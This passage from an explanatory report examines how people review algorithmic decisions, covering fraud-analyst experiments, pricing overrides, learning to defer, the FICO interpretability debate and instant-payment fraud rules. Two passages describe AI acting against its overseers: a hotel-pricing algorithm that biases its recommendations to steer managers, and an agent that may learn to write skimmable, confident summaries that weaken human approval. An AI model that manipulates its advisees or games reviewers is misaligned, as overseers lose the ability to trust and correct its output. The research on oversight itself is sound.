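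Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts, on orders they had not seen before. This time 15% of the orders were fraudulent, and the analysts reviewed 500 under each condition. They could also pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Two extra conditions served as placebos. One gave explanations that listed randomly chosen features, and the other gave explanations that listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

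| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 | Revenue lost to errors, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Score and SHAP explanation | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
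| Score and LIME explanation | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

With a realistic share of fraud, the score raised accuracy instead of lowering it, but it didn't save the retailer a significant amount of money. The explanations didn't improve the analysts' decisions either, and the real ones did no better than the placebos.

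### Counting the money

The last column of the table shows *percent dollar regret*, the main measure in the second study, by Amarasinghe and colleagues. It is the share of possible revenue, including customers' future purchases, that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. They put the cost of a missed fraud at three times the value of the order, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a charge to the card processors and may attract more thieves. They put the cost of a false decline at 0.8 times the order's value, made up of 0.5 for a 50% chance that the customer gives up the purchase and 0.3 for a 10% chance that the retailer loses future purchases worth three times the order.

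For a $200 order, a missed fraud therefore costs $600 and a false decline $160. By the threshold formula from the previous section, the retailer should decline an order when its probability of fraud exceeds 0.8/(0.8 + 3), or about 21%. This gives the retailer a rough value for *m*, the cost of a false decline, which banks struggle to find. The value is rough because it counts lost revenue rather than lost profit, and because the researchers assumed the even chance of a lost sale when they could not determine it from the data.

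Accuracy improved while the financial result hardly changed because the score reduced wrongful refusals but not missed frauds, which are the expensive errors. With the score in view, the analysts refused 12.0% of legitimate orders instead of 18.7%, but they caught about the same share of frauds, 49%. Accuracy is also a poor guide to revenue. Approving every order would have been 85% accurate, better than the analysts managed under any condition, but it would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value. On the same assumption, refusing every order would have lost 20%, and the analysts saved the retailer roughly four percentage points compared with approving every order. Neither study tested the most relevant alternative, in which the software decides every order by a single cut-off score.

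Most of the time saved in the second study came from analysts passing fewer orders to senior colleagues. They passed on 5.9% of orders without the score and 2.2% with it. The researchers added ten minutes for each order passed on, so this drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. The analysts' own reading time fell by only about six seconds. The saving is worthwhile if the analysts were able to judge for themselves the orders they no longer passed on.

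The analysts said they were certain of 12% of their decisions when they saw only the purchase details, 24% when they also saw the score, and 36% when they saw a LIME explanation as well. The LIME condition also lost the most revenue, although its difference from the score alone was not significant. A firm that asked its reviewers which display they preferred might well choose the wrong one.

### How much three people can show

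Both studies assigned orders to the conditions at random, but the same three analysts went through the stages in the same sequence: purchase details, then the score, then the explanations. Practice could account for some of the speed attributed to the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the placebos. To rule this out, researchers would need to show different displays to different analysts, but only these three were available.

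The sample of frauds was also small, since an arm with 500 orders and a fraud rate of 15% contains only about 75. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the real explanations. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few frauds, a real drop of ten points would usually not reach significance. The results are therefore compatible with explanations causing analysts to miss somewhat more fraud, as well as with explanations having no effect.

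The two studies agree on explanations more than the second one suggests. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that Jesus and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but the earlier study reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The studies do disagree about the effect of the score, and the change in the share of fraud may explain why. Three analysts are too few to show how much a typical reviewer gains from a score. For other retailers, the safest lesson is to test reviewers on their usual mix of cases and to count errors in money.

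Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the score did not help the analysts catch more fraud because the model picked up signals they would have noticed themselves. In any field, a reviewer with the same information as the model can save little by checking it. In the pricing experiments, people know something the model does not.

### Managers who override prices

Software that nobody watches can set absurd prices. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall a textbook that rose to $23 million as algorithms tracked competitors' prices, and thousands of products that went on sale at £0.01. A human reviewer would have caught both errors. But firms usually allow overrides because managers might have information that the software lacks. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) takes this possibility as the starting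 point for its test at a car-parts retailer.

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, lets software choose a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each follow one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it with a deeper discount. They may spot a fashion trend before it appears in the sales data, but they apply the same discount in every country. Their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

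Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested these overrides in two field experiments in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024). Three of the four researchers work at Zalando. The researchers ranked the proposed overrides by the predicted profit margin at the manager's price relative to the margin at the software's price. In the worse half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, they blocked a random share of the overrides for 15 days without telling the category managers. Blocking raised prices by about 30% and reduced the number of items sold by 65% and revenue by 60%, but it increased profit by 237%. That percentage is so high partly because profits with the overrides were small, and some of these products would have made a loss.

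The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their rank. For the products managers had wanted to discount, prices rose by about 14% and revenue fell by 38%, but overall profit did not change significantly. Blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse-ranked half appeared to raise it, though this increase was not statistically significant.

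Some of the good overrides used no information that the software lacked. Zalando limits how far its software can change a price from one week to the next, in case a forecast is badly wrong, but a manager can exceed these limits. Huelden and colleagues think this explains the profitable overrides, in which the manager proposes a large change and the software's own prediction supports it. However, two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. A coat that does not sell this month may need a deeper discount later, so a manager who cuts the price early to clear stock could look worse in a two-week experiment than over a whole season.

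When one business sells to another, the price is often a negotiation, so the salesperson should have a greater advantage.

In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) studied a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. They used each salesperson's past quotes to build a model of how that person sets prices, then showed the salesperson the model's price in real time. Profit on these quotes was 11% higher than in a control group. The model had less information about the customer than the salesperson, but it applied the salesperson's pricing policy consistently, whereas people's judgement varies from one quote to the next.

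The salesperson still made the final pricing decision in that experiment. The researchers then calculated that the model would have earned more on most quotes if it had set the prices itself, but that salespeople would have earned more on unusual or complex ones. Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, says orders from new customers also benefit from a person. In the same calculations, the most profitable arrangement used a second model to predict whether the salesperson or the pricing model would do better on each quote and assign it accordingly.

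*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2026) studies hotel managers who receive price recommendations from an algorithm and set the room prices themselves. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, from Wagner's university, reports that the volume of recommendations makes it hard for managers to adjust prices. Each change takes effort, so the manager's interests differ from the algorithm's objective, which is only to get the best price. In the researchers' model, the algorithm responds by biasing its recommendations. For instance, it might exaggerate a change that the manager would otherwise ignore. The final prices are then worse than they could be, even if the manager knows the hotel well.

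So people lost money when they applied one price to very different markets, priced similar orders inconsistently or had too many prices to attend to. They earned money on unusual orders and when a large price change was justified but the software's limits prevented it. Seniority or years of experience would not separate the gains from the losses, but a prediction for each override or quote did so fairly well at both Zalando and the aluminium seller.

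### Who tries harder when the machine decides

A reviewer's error rate also depends on effort, and effort may fall as the software improves. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this problem. A firm must choose among several actions whose results are unknown at first. The best action for the firm is worth 1 to the firm and β to its employee. The best action for the employee is worth 1 to the employee and α to the firm. Some other actions are so bad that nobody would choose without knowing which action is which, and doing nothing is worth zero to both.

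The AI finds out what the actions are worth with probability *E*, and it recommends the firm's favourite. The employee finds out with probability *e*, which depends on effort. Suppose that this effort costs the employee *e*²/2. If the employee has the final say, the firm's expected payoff is

*e*α + (1 − *e*)*E*

The employee picks their own favourite if they know which it is, and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation if there is one. If the AI has the final say, the payoff is

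*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α

In this case, the employee's knowledge matters only if the AI has found nothing.

The employee takes this into account when choosing how much effort to make. An employee with the final say gains 1 from finding the answer but gives up the AI's recommendation, which is worth β*E* on average, so effort is *e* = 1 − β*E*. Under AI authority, effort helps only when the AI fails, which happens in a fraction 1 − *E* of cases, so *e* = 1 − *E*. The table shows the results when α is 0.8 and β is 0.5.

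| AI capability, *E* | Effort if the person decides | Firm's payoff | Effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.740 | 0.40 | 0.728 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.765 | 0.30 | 0.772 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.800 | 0.20 | 0.832 |

At a capability of 0.6, the firm does slightly better to leave the decision to the person. At 0.7 it should give the decision to the AI, and the change comes at exactly two-thirds. At both levels, the firm earns less than the 0.8 it would earn with no AI, because the AI makes the employee less diligent and isn't good enough to make up for it. With these numbers, the firm gains from the AI only when the AI's capability exceeds 0.75 and the AI has the final say.

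The size of this effect depends on the assumptions. With this effort cost, an employee working alone always finds the answer, which few real employees do. The model also leaves out pay and supervision, which a firm could use to keep people alert. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm might choose a less reliable AI, or one whose recommendations its employees dislike, so that employees keep trying.

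The fraud experiments give this idea only weak support. In the first, the analysts caught 36% of the frauds without the score and 25% with it. That drop is consistent with reliance on the model, but it was not statistically significant. In the second, the share they caught hardly changed.

### Review for every case, or only for some

If reviewers add little on many cases and try less as the software improves, requiring a person to approve every decision could be expensive and prevent few errors. Green (2022) went further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, arguing that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require, and that the policies then lend legitimacy to faulty systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that people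 working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results where people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen them where the AI alone was better.

An average over many experiments does not rule out useful review in a particular firm. The usual proposal, which the internet retailer follows, is to send people only the cases about which the model is uncertain. This may not reduce errors the most, because those cases may be just as hard for a person. Suppose the software would be wrong about one order 40% of the time and a reviewer 38% of the time. For another order of the same value, the software would be wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer 1%. A rule based on uncertainty would send the first order to the reviewer, reducing the error rate by two percentage points, although reviewing the second would reduce it by nine.

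The better test is how much the person would improve on the model, and the aluminium seller's second model predicts roughly that. Computer scientists call the general method *learning to defer*. A system learns from past decisions which cases to leave to the model and which to give to a person, or in some versions, to which person.

### Deferring to a busy team

Early versions of learning to defer took little account of workload. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if one fraud analyst is better than the rest of the team at everything, such a system will send that analyst every case. The team would do better to save the best analyst for the cases where the others are most likely to make mistakes.

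Suppose a team has 100 easy orders and 100 hard ones, and each of its two analysts can review 100. The first analyst errs on 5% of easy orders and 10% of hard ones, and the second on 6% and 30%. The first is better at both, but the difference is much greater on the hard orders. If the first analyst reviews the hard orders and the second reviews the easy ones, the team makes 16 errors. If they swap, it makes 35, and if they share both kinds equally, it makes about 26.

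*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes a system that divides cases between a model and human analysts in two stages. The system first learns to estimate how likely the model and each analyst are to be wrong about a given case. It then assigns the whole batch together, so that no analyst receives more cases than they can handle. Assigning cases one by one would use up the best analyst's time on whichever cases arrived first.

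The first stage needs data that few firms have. Many methods require a human judgement on every case in the training set, and some require several, but a retailer whose software handles 85% of its orders has no human judgements on most of them. *FiFAR* (2023), a public dataset for this kind of research, therefore supplies simulated analysts. Its designers control how accurate each analyst is, which features of a case influence them, how biased they are towards a protected group and how many cases they can take, so researchers can compare methods under the same conditions. But simulated analysts do not get tired or become careless after a run of easy approvals, so the gains in such tests may not carry over to human reviewers.

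The missing outcomes of refused orders also prevent the system from distinguishing a careful analyst from one who refuses too many orders. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* notes that learning to defer cannot handle such gaps, because it has to compare each person's decisions with the true outcomes.

### Software to hand a decision to

A person can also decide which cases to hand to the software. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a delegate that acts without review, either because the person and the machine have no time to confer or because the person wants to save effort. The person and the delegate each see only part of the situation. The person hands over a case if the delegate would do better on average across all the cases that look the same to that person.

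The paper's example is software that books flights, illustrated here with invented prices. The traveller knows whether a trip is for business or a holiday, while the software has data only on whether fares are rising or falling. The four combinations of trip type and fare direction are equally common. For a business trip, the right price to accept is always $400, because the employer's rules fix it. For a holiday, it is $200 when fares are rising and $100 when they are falling. Loss is the squared error, as in the paper.

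The software would be most accurate across all trips if it accepted $300 when fares are rising and $250 when they are falling, but the traveller would never use it. On business trips the traveller already knows the answer, and on holidays a guess of $150 is never more than $50 out, while the software would be out by at least $100. If the software instead accepts $200 and $100, it is very inaccurate for business trips, and its average loss over all four cases doubles. But the traveller will now leave every holiday booking to the software and make every business booking personally, and together they will make no errors.

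A firm therefore cannot choose the best delegate by comparing accuracy scores alone. It also has to know which cases people will hand over, which depends on how the delegate performs. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best design is computationally hard in general, though they give efficient methods for some special cases. One shortcut is to release a delegate, see where people use it and retrain it for those cases. In their simulations this often worked quite well but did not always find the best design. In the flight example it would fail at the start, because travellers would never use the first version and the designer would have nothing to learn from.

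### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent that carries out a long task, such as writing and testing a program, often stops to ask its user to approve the next step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this arrangement wears down the people it relies on. Users receive so many requests that they stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans and results faster than anyone can check them. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

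Such shortcuts are tempting when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 200 would cause harm, a user who approves everything without reading it saves time and is right in 99.5% of cases. Nothing discourages the habit until a harmful request arrives. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if the developer then trains the agent on users' approvals, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken review further.

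This position paper relies partly on developers' own accounts of losing concentration. It also responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while it works. That difference is real, but it does not show how quickly reviewers of agents lose their skill or whether practice could restore it.

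Several of the remedies they propose would be easy to test on fraud analysts too. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, so that it does not sway them. An agent could finish a whole unit of work and submit it for one careful review, instead of asking for permission at every step. The firm could also plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors probably misses about 40% of real errors of the same kind, which gives the firm an estimate of *h* without waiting for a customer to complain. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and an agent's most serious mistakes may be of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

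## Whether an uninterpretable model is needed: the FICO challenge and the debate around it

Post-hoc explanations did little for the retailer's fraud analysts. The retailer could instead use a model simple enough for them to read, if it caught as much fraud. Many people in machine learning expect it would catch less, because they assume that models that are easier to understand are less accurate. A 2018 contest gave them reason to doubt this, although it concerned loans rather than card payments.

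### The contest

The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) produces the main consumer credit score in the United States. Its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge gave entrants anonymised records of homeowners who had applied for a home equity line of credit, which lets them borrow against the value of their house. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), which compares several models on the same data, reports 10,459 records and credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000. Each record has 23 features from credit bureaus, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts. Entrants had to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on their payments within two years. About half of the borrowers did, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

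FICO also asked for explanations, both of the model as a whole and of single predictions. An IBM team won first place with a model of two rules, each with three conditions. Its accuracy was 72%, against about 74% for the best model of any kind, according to *AI Explainability 360* (2021). In the judging, data scientists who knew the field saw each entry's explanations without its predictions and had to work out what the model had predicted. Two short rules have an obvious advantage in such a test. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) objects that the task FICO described did not require good explanations, since an uninterpretable algorithm might solve it by predicting accurately.

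### How an additive scorecard reaches a decision

Researchers from Duke University and two other universities won a separate prize, the FICO Recognition Award. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes their entry, an *additive scorecard*, which gives points for each feature separately and adds them up. The team sorted the 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history, and built a small scorecard for each group.

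One group contains a single feature, the external risk estimate, which summarises the applicant's credit record. Higher values are better. The model adds 0.782 points if the estimate is below 64, 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81. It then subtracts 1.094 points for every applicant whose estimate is on record. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four cut-offs and gets 1.799 points. An applicant with an estimate of 78 is below only the last and gets −0.326. The team did not allow negative points for falling below a cut-off, so a worse estimate can never make an applicant look safer. FICO had required this kind of consistency for several features.

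The points become a probability through the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

where *s* is the number of points plus a constant. The team's published example is an applicant in the lowest band with a risk of 81.9%. That implies a constant of about −0.29, from which the other risks in the table follow.

| External risk estimate | Points | Risk judged on this feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | +1.799 | 81.9% |
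| 64–70 | +1.017 | 67.4% |
| 71–75 | +0.269 | 49.5% |
| 76–80 | −0.326 | 35.1% |
| 81 or more | −1.094 | 20.1% |

The model multiplies each of the ten risks by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies the same formula again to get the overall risk. For one applicant in the team's demonstration, late payments contributed 1.973 to the total and length of credit history contributed 1.947. The overall risk was 95.2%, which corresponds to a total of about 2.99. If both contributions had been half as large, the total would have been about 1.03 and the risk 74%. A clerk with a calculator could confirm that a lender that refuses anyone with a risk above 50% would have refused this applicant in either case.

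Listing the main reasons is harder than it looks, even with a model like this. The team's program gives four for the same applicant. The third is that their accounts average 48 months old or less, and the fourth is that they average 69 months old or less, which already follows from the third.

### Accuracy beside the black boxes

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, compared the scorecard with a range of other models. They trained most of these twice, once on the original features and once on those features cut into bands, as in the table above. Logistic regression is a weighted sum of features, while random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees.

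| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, features in bands |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer scorecard (the contest entry's design) | – | 73.8% |
| Single-layer scorecard | – | 73.6% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |
| Neural network, two layers | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Neural network, eight layers | 67.4% | 72.2% |

Each figure is an average over ten splits of the data, and the results varied by about two percentage points or more between splits, so the leading models are effectively tied. Cutting the features into bands improved every model in the table by two to five points, which is more than a lender would gain by switching from the scorecard to any of the black-box models.

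The team ran the rival models itself, and researchers usually put more work into their own model than into the ones they compare it with. But IBM's result supports the same conclusion. On this dataset, a lender would have lost little or no accuracy by choosing a model its staff could understand.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke and a member of the team, argues from cases like this one that organisations should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). She writes that FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. In the paper on its entry, the team says more mildly that the guidelines did not necessarily call for an interpretable model.

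She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box everywhere, because if it did, the owner could discard the black box and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether their case is one of those. Such explanations may still help a developer look for faults, but they are less adequate for a customer who wants to know why the bank refused a particular payment.

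An explanation can also reproduce a model's answers while giving the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS scores, found that the simpler model relied on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks that COMPAS may not use race at all, and that the simpler model relied on race because it correlates with age and criminal history. Her argument doesn't settle whether the scores treat racial groups fairly.

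Complicated models also lead to mistakes when people use them. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three entries. A judge who has information that the model doesn't use, such as how serious the current crime is, cannot tell how far to adjust a score without knowing what went into it. A bank employee who learns that a customer is on holiday has the same difficulty with a fraud score.

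Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth when the data are structured, that is, arranged in a table of meaningful features. In Broward County, Florida, a three-rule model based on age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. The large improvements came when the team could see what a model was doing, found faults in the data and corrected them.

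She also gives a reason to expect such results elsewhere. Many different models can usually fit a finite dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and she calls these models a *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. This is a conjecture, and finding the readable model may take a lot of computing and expertise. That model may also be slightly less accurate than the best one, so its accuracy has to be good enough for the purpose.

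Rudin gives a commercial reason why organisations use black boxes even if interpretable models often do as well. A company can charge for each COMPAS score, but nobody would pay repeatedly for three rules that fit on a card. The company also loses nothing when a faulty score keeps someone in prison. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

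### From loans to stolen cards

Loan data suit this argument unusually well. Credit bureaus had already turned each applicant's history into 23 meaningful numbers, which the contest team gives as the reason most algorithms would perform about equally. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more for images and sound, where the data are pixels or recordings. Fraud data fall somewhere between the two, because the models start from a long list of payments from which somebody has to construct the features.

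Suppose thieves start testing a card with a $2 purchase at a car park and then buy a phone within ten minutes. A scorecard that adds points for a small purchase and points for an expensive phone will miss much of this fraud, because the warning sign is the order and timing of the purchases. An analyst who has spotted the pattern can add it as a feature, and the scorecard will then detect it and stay readable. A neural network trained on whole sequences of payments may find the pattern before any analyst does. Rudin argues that a well-built interpretable model could find hidden patterns too, but in fraud the builder would have to keep up as thieves change their methods.

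The gains that Visa's researchers report for models trained on transaction sequences may come from more data or better training than the older systems had, rather than from complexity that nobody can follow. To learn how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using an interpretable model, a bank would have to train a carefully built scorecard and a sequence model on the same histories and test both on the same later payments.

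Even a small gap in accuracy would matter at the scale of card payments. In the earlier example of a million payments a day, suppose a scorecard catches 78% of frauds instead of 80%, and wrongly flags 0.55% of legitimate payments instead of 0.5%. At $200 for each fraud and $10 for each false decline, the bank loses another $9,000 a day, or about $3.3 million a year. It might pay that for a model its staff can check. But a difference this small could not be detected in the FICO data, because results varied by two percentage points from one split to the next.

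### Thieves who read the model

In fraud detection, unlike in many other fields, secrecy is useful because it makes a model harder to game. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists "gaming the system" among the objections to full transparency, along with the loss of privacy and of competitive advantage. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, partly for the sake of interpretability. Borrowers have learned to game these models, raising their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This lowers their ratio of debt to credit but doesn't make them better able to repay.

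Rudin replies that people can game a system only if it is badly designed. If a credit score measured the right things, borrowers would have to become more creditworthy to raise it, and publishing it would do good. That is a reasonable hope for borrowers, but it does not apply to card fraud, because a thief cannot become the rightful cardholder and can only imitate one. If a bank announces that it checks purchases above $500 from unfamiliar shops, the thief will spend $499 to avoid the check.

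A bank can avoid most of this by using a readable model and keeping it secret. Its analysts and its regulator could then follow every decision, but customers and thieves could not see how the model works. Secrecy gives a very simple model limited protection, because a thief with many stolen card numbers can try different amounts and see which ones pass. Complex models are not necessarily safe either. Lipton points out that researchers have fooled image-recognition networks with changes too small for a person to see.

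### Tested results without reasons

The case for accepting decisions without explanations has come largely from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they had a clear theory that this would stop the disease from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. People who cite these examples argue that trust should rest on tested results. They add that an experienced doctor's judgement is itself opaque, and that a hospital will miss diagnoses it could have made if it chooses a less accurate model because people can interpret it.

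Both sides cite a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Lipton writes that the model rated patients with asthma as lower-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthmatics would lose the care that had kept them alive. Someone who can read the model might notice the odd result for asthma and remove it. The opposing view is that the model correctly predicted deaths under the usual treatment, and that the mistake was to use it for a decision it hadn't been tested on. A readable model may even encourage such mistakes, since people tend to treat the factors it lists as causes. Still, reading the model is an easy way to catch this error, and a trial might catch it only after some patients had gone without treatment.

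Pedeferri (2021) is about Maya Krishnan's objection, made in *Against Interpretability*, that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or detecting discrimination, and can often reach those ends in other ways. A bank that suspects its model refuses too many customers from one district can compare false declines by district without interpreting the model. This works for groups if the bank knows which refusals were false, but it is less useful to a single customer who wants to show that the bank got one fact wrong.

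Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect a double standard, arguing that critics hold software to an unrealistic level of transparency because they overestimate how transparent people are. Young (2022) reports that a psychological study by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues supports part of this argument. It found that people wrongly believe they understand how others reach decisions, and so are less troubled when a judge or a doctor gives no reasons.

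Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, separates the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque software is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, nobody should be concerned with making it more transparent. Hill attacks the second, which looks weak. If a bank's clerks and its software both explain decisions poorly, customers can still ask for better explanations of the software's decisions, particularly if a scorecard would supply them at little cost. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a double standard, describing two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet the higher standard. Scale is another reason to treat software and clerks differently, since a fault in the model affects every customer at once, while a clerk's bad habit affects only that clerk's customers.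 On the other hand, a bank can look for faults in its software by running a million invented payments through it, which it could not do with a clerk.

### What counts as interpretable

Some of the disagreement arises because "interpretability" has several meanings. Lipton distinguishes between being able to work through the whole model in a reasonable time, understanding each of its parts, and knowing that the training method will reliably settle on one solution. Post-hoc explanations are a separate category, since they can be informative without showing how the model works. A person can easily work through IBM's two rules. Each part of the ten-part scorecard is understandable, but few people could keep all its cut-offs in mind. A linear model with thousands of features might not be interpretable in either of the first two senses, and Lipton argues that it could be less transparent than a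 small neural network.

He also suggests that people could trust a model without understanding how it works. If the model makes mistakes only on cases that people also get wrong, letting it decide does not reduce expected accuracy. If it fails on cases that people find easy, human supervision may always have some advantage. A bank can check this by comparing the model's errors with people's, case by case.

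Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, call the formal conditions for interpretability an open question and propose three for a user with limited time. The model must use each concept in the same sense as the user, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in ways simple enough for the user to follow. They report language models that meet these conditions and perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, and they conclude that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy results from how people design models. Their evidence does not cover payment data. Their definition also depends on the user, so a model that a fraud analyst can interpret may still be unintelligible to a customer whose card it refuses.

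### How much testing would be enough

However thoroughly a black box had been tested on its own, Rudin would still want its owner to have seriously tried to build an interpretable model and found it less accurate. She has not yet found a high-stakes decision that needs a complete black box, but she accepts that one may exist.

Those who put tested accuracy first also set demanding conditions. In medicine, they want developers to test a model on the exact decision it will make, using data from varied settings, and then compare it with current practice in a trial on new patients. After that, they want the hospital to keep auditing the model and use it only for that decision. Zerilli and colleagues would presumably add that the people it replaces should face the same test.

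A card issuer could meet most of these demands with one experiment. For several months, it would score the same payments with its black-box model, its best scorecard and its existing system, and approve a random sample of the payments that any of them would refuse. It could then compare the total losses from each, including those from false declines. If the scorecard came close to the black box, the issuer would have little reason to use a model its staff cannot interpret. If the black box did much better, Rudin's rule would permit its use. Without the random approvals, the experiment could not settle the debate, because the issuer would not learn how many of its refusals were mistakes.

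## Instant bank transfers: a ten-second limit and a legal pause

Card fraudsters imitate the customer, whereas in *authorised push payment fraud* (APP fraud) a criminal tricks the real customer into sending the money. A caller might pose as a woman's bank and persuade her to move £8,000 to a "safe account" that the caller controls. Other criminals sell goods that do not exist, offer fake investments, or feign a romance for months before asking for help with a bill.

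Banks in the European Union have at most ten seconds to stop a suspicious instant euro transfer, because the law requires the money to arrive within that time. The United Kingdom lets a bank hold a suspicious transfer for up to four business days while its staff investigate.

### A genuine customer who insists

Most of the signs that card-fraud software looks for are missing in authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the customer is who she claims to be, uses her own phone and passes every identity check. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, describes other difficulties. Transfers carry less data than card payments, and a criminal can coach the victim to behave normally. Victims often ignore or disbelieve warnings. Fraud staff call convincing them "breaking the spell", and it can take several calls,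 some lasting hours.

Small, one-off payments are the hardest to stop. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that prevention in these cases was "almost non-existent". The delegation rule may explain this. Suppose one in ten flagged payments is a scam, a call persuades half of the victims to stop, and each call costs £20. Calling saves 5% of the payment on average, so it is worthwhile only for payments above £400, even before counting the delay to genuine payers. Fake sales made up 55% of British APP fraud cases in April 2023 but only 23% of the value, so many of them probably fall below such a threshold.

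### What fits into ten seconds

The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), applies at all hours, every day. According to the European Parliament's *Ensuring euro money transfers arrive within ten seconds*, the bank must tell the payer within ten seconds whether the money has arrived. If no confirmation comes, the bank must restore the payer's account, as Mondaq's *Instant payments regulation* (2024) explains. Euro-area banks had to be able to receive instant transfers by 9 January 2025 and to send them by 9 October 2025.

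No employee can investigate a payment in ten seconds. The software can score the transfer and refuse it, and customers can set their own limit on the size of instant transfers. The regulation moves two slower checks outside the ten seconds. Banks screen all their customers against sanctions lists at least once a day instead of checking each instant transfer. Before the payer authorises a transfer, the bank compares the name she has entered with the name on the receiving account. If the names differ, the bank warns her, but she can still go ahead. This *payee verification* is free, and the ECB notes that it covers ordinary euro transfers as well as instant ones.

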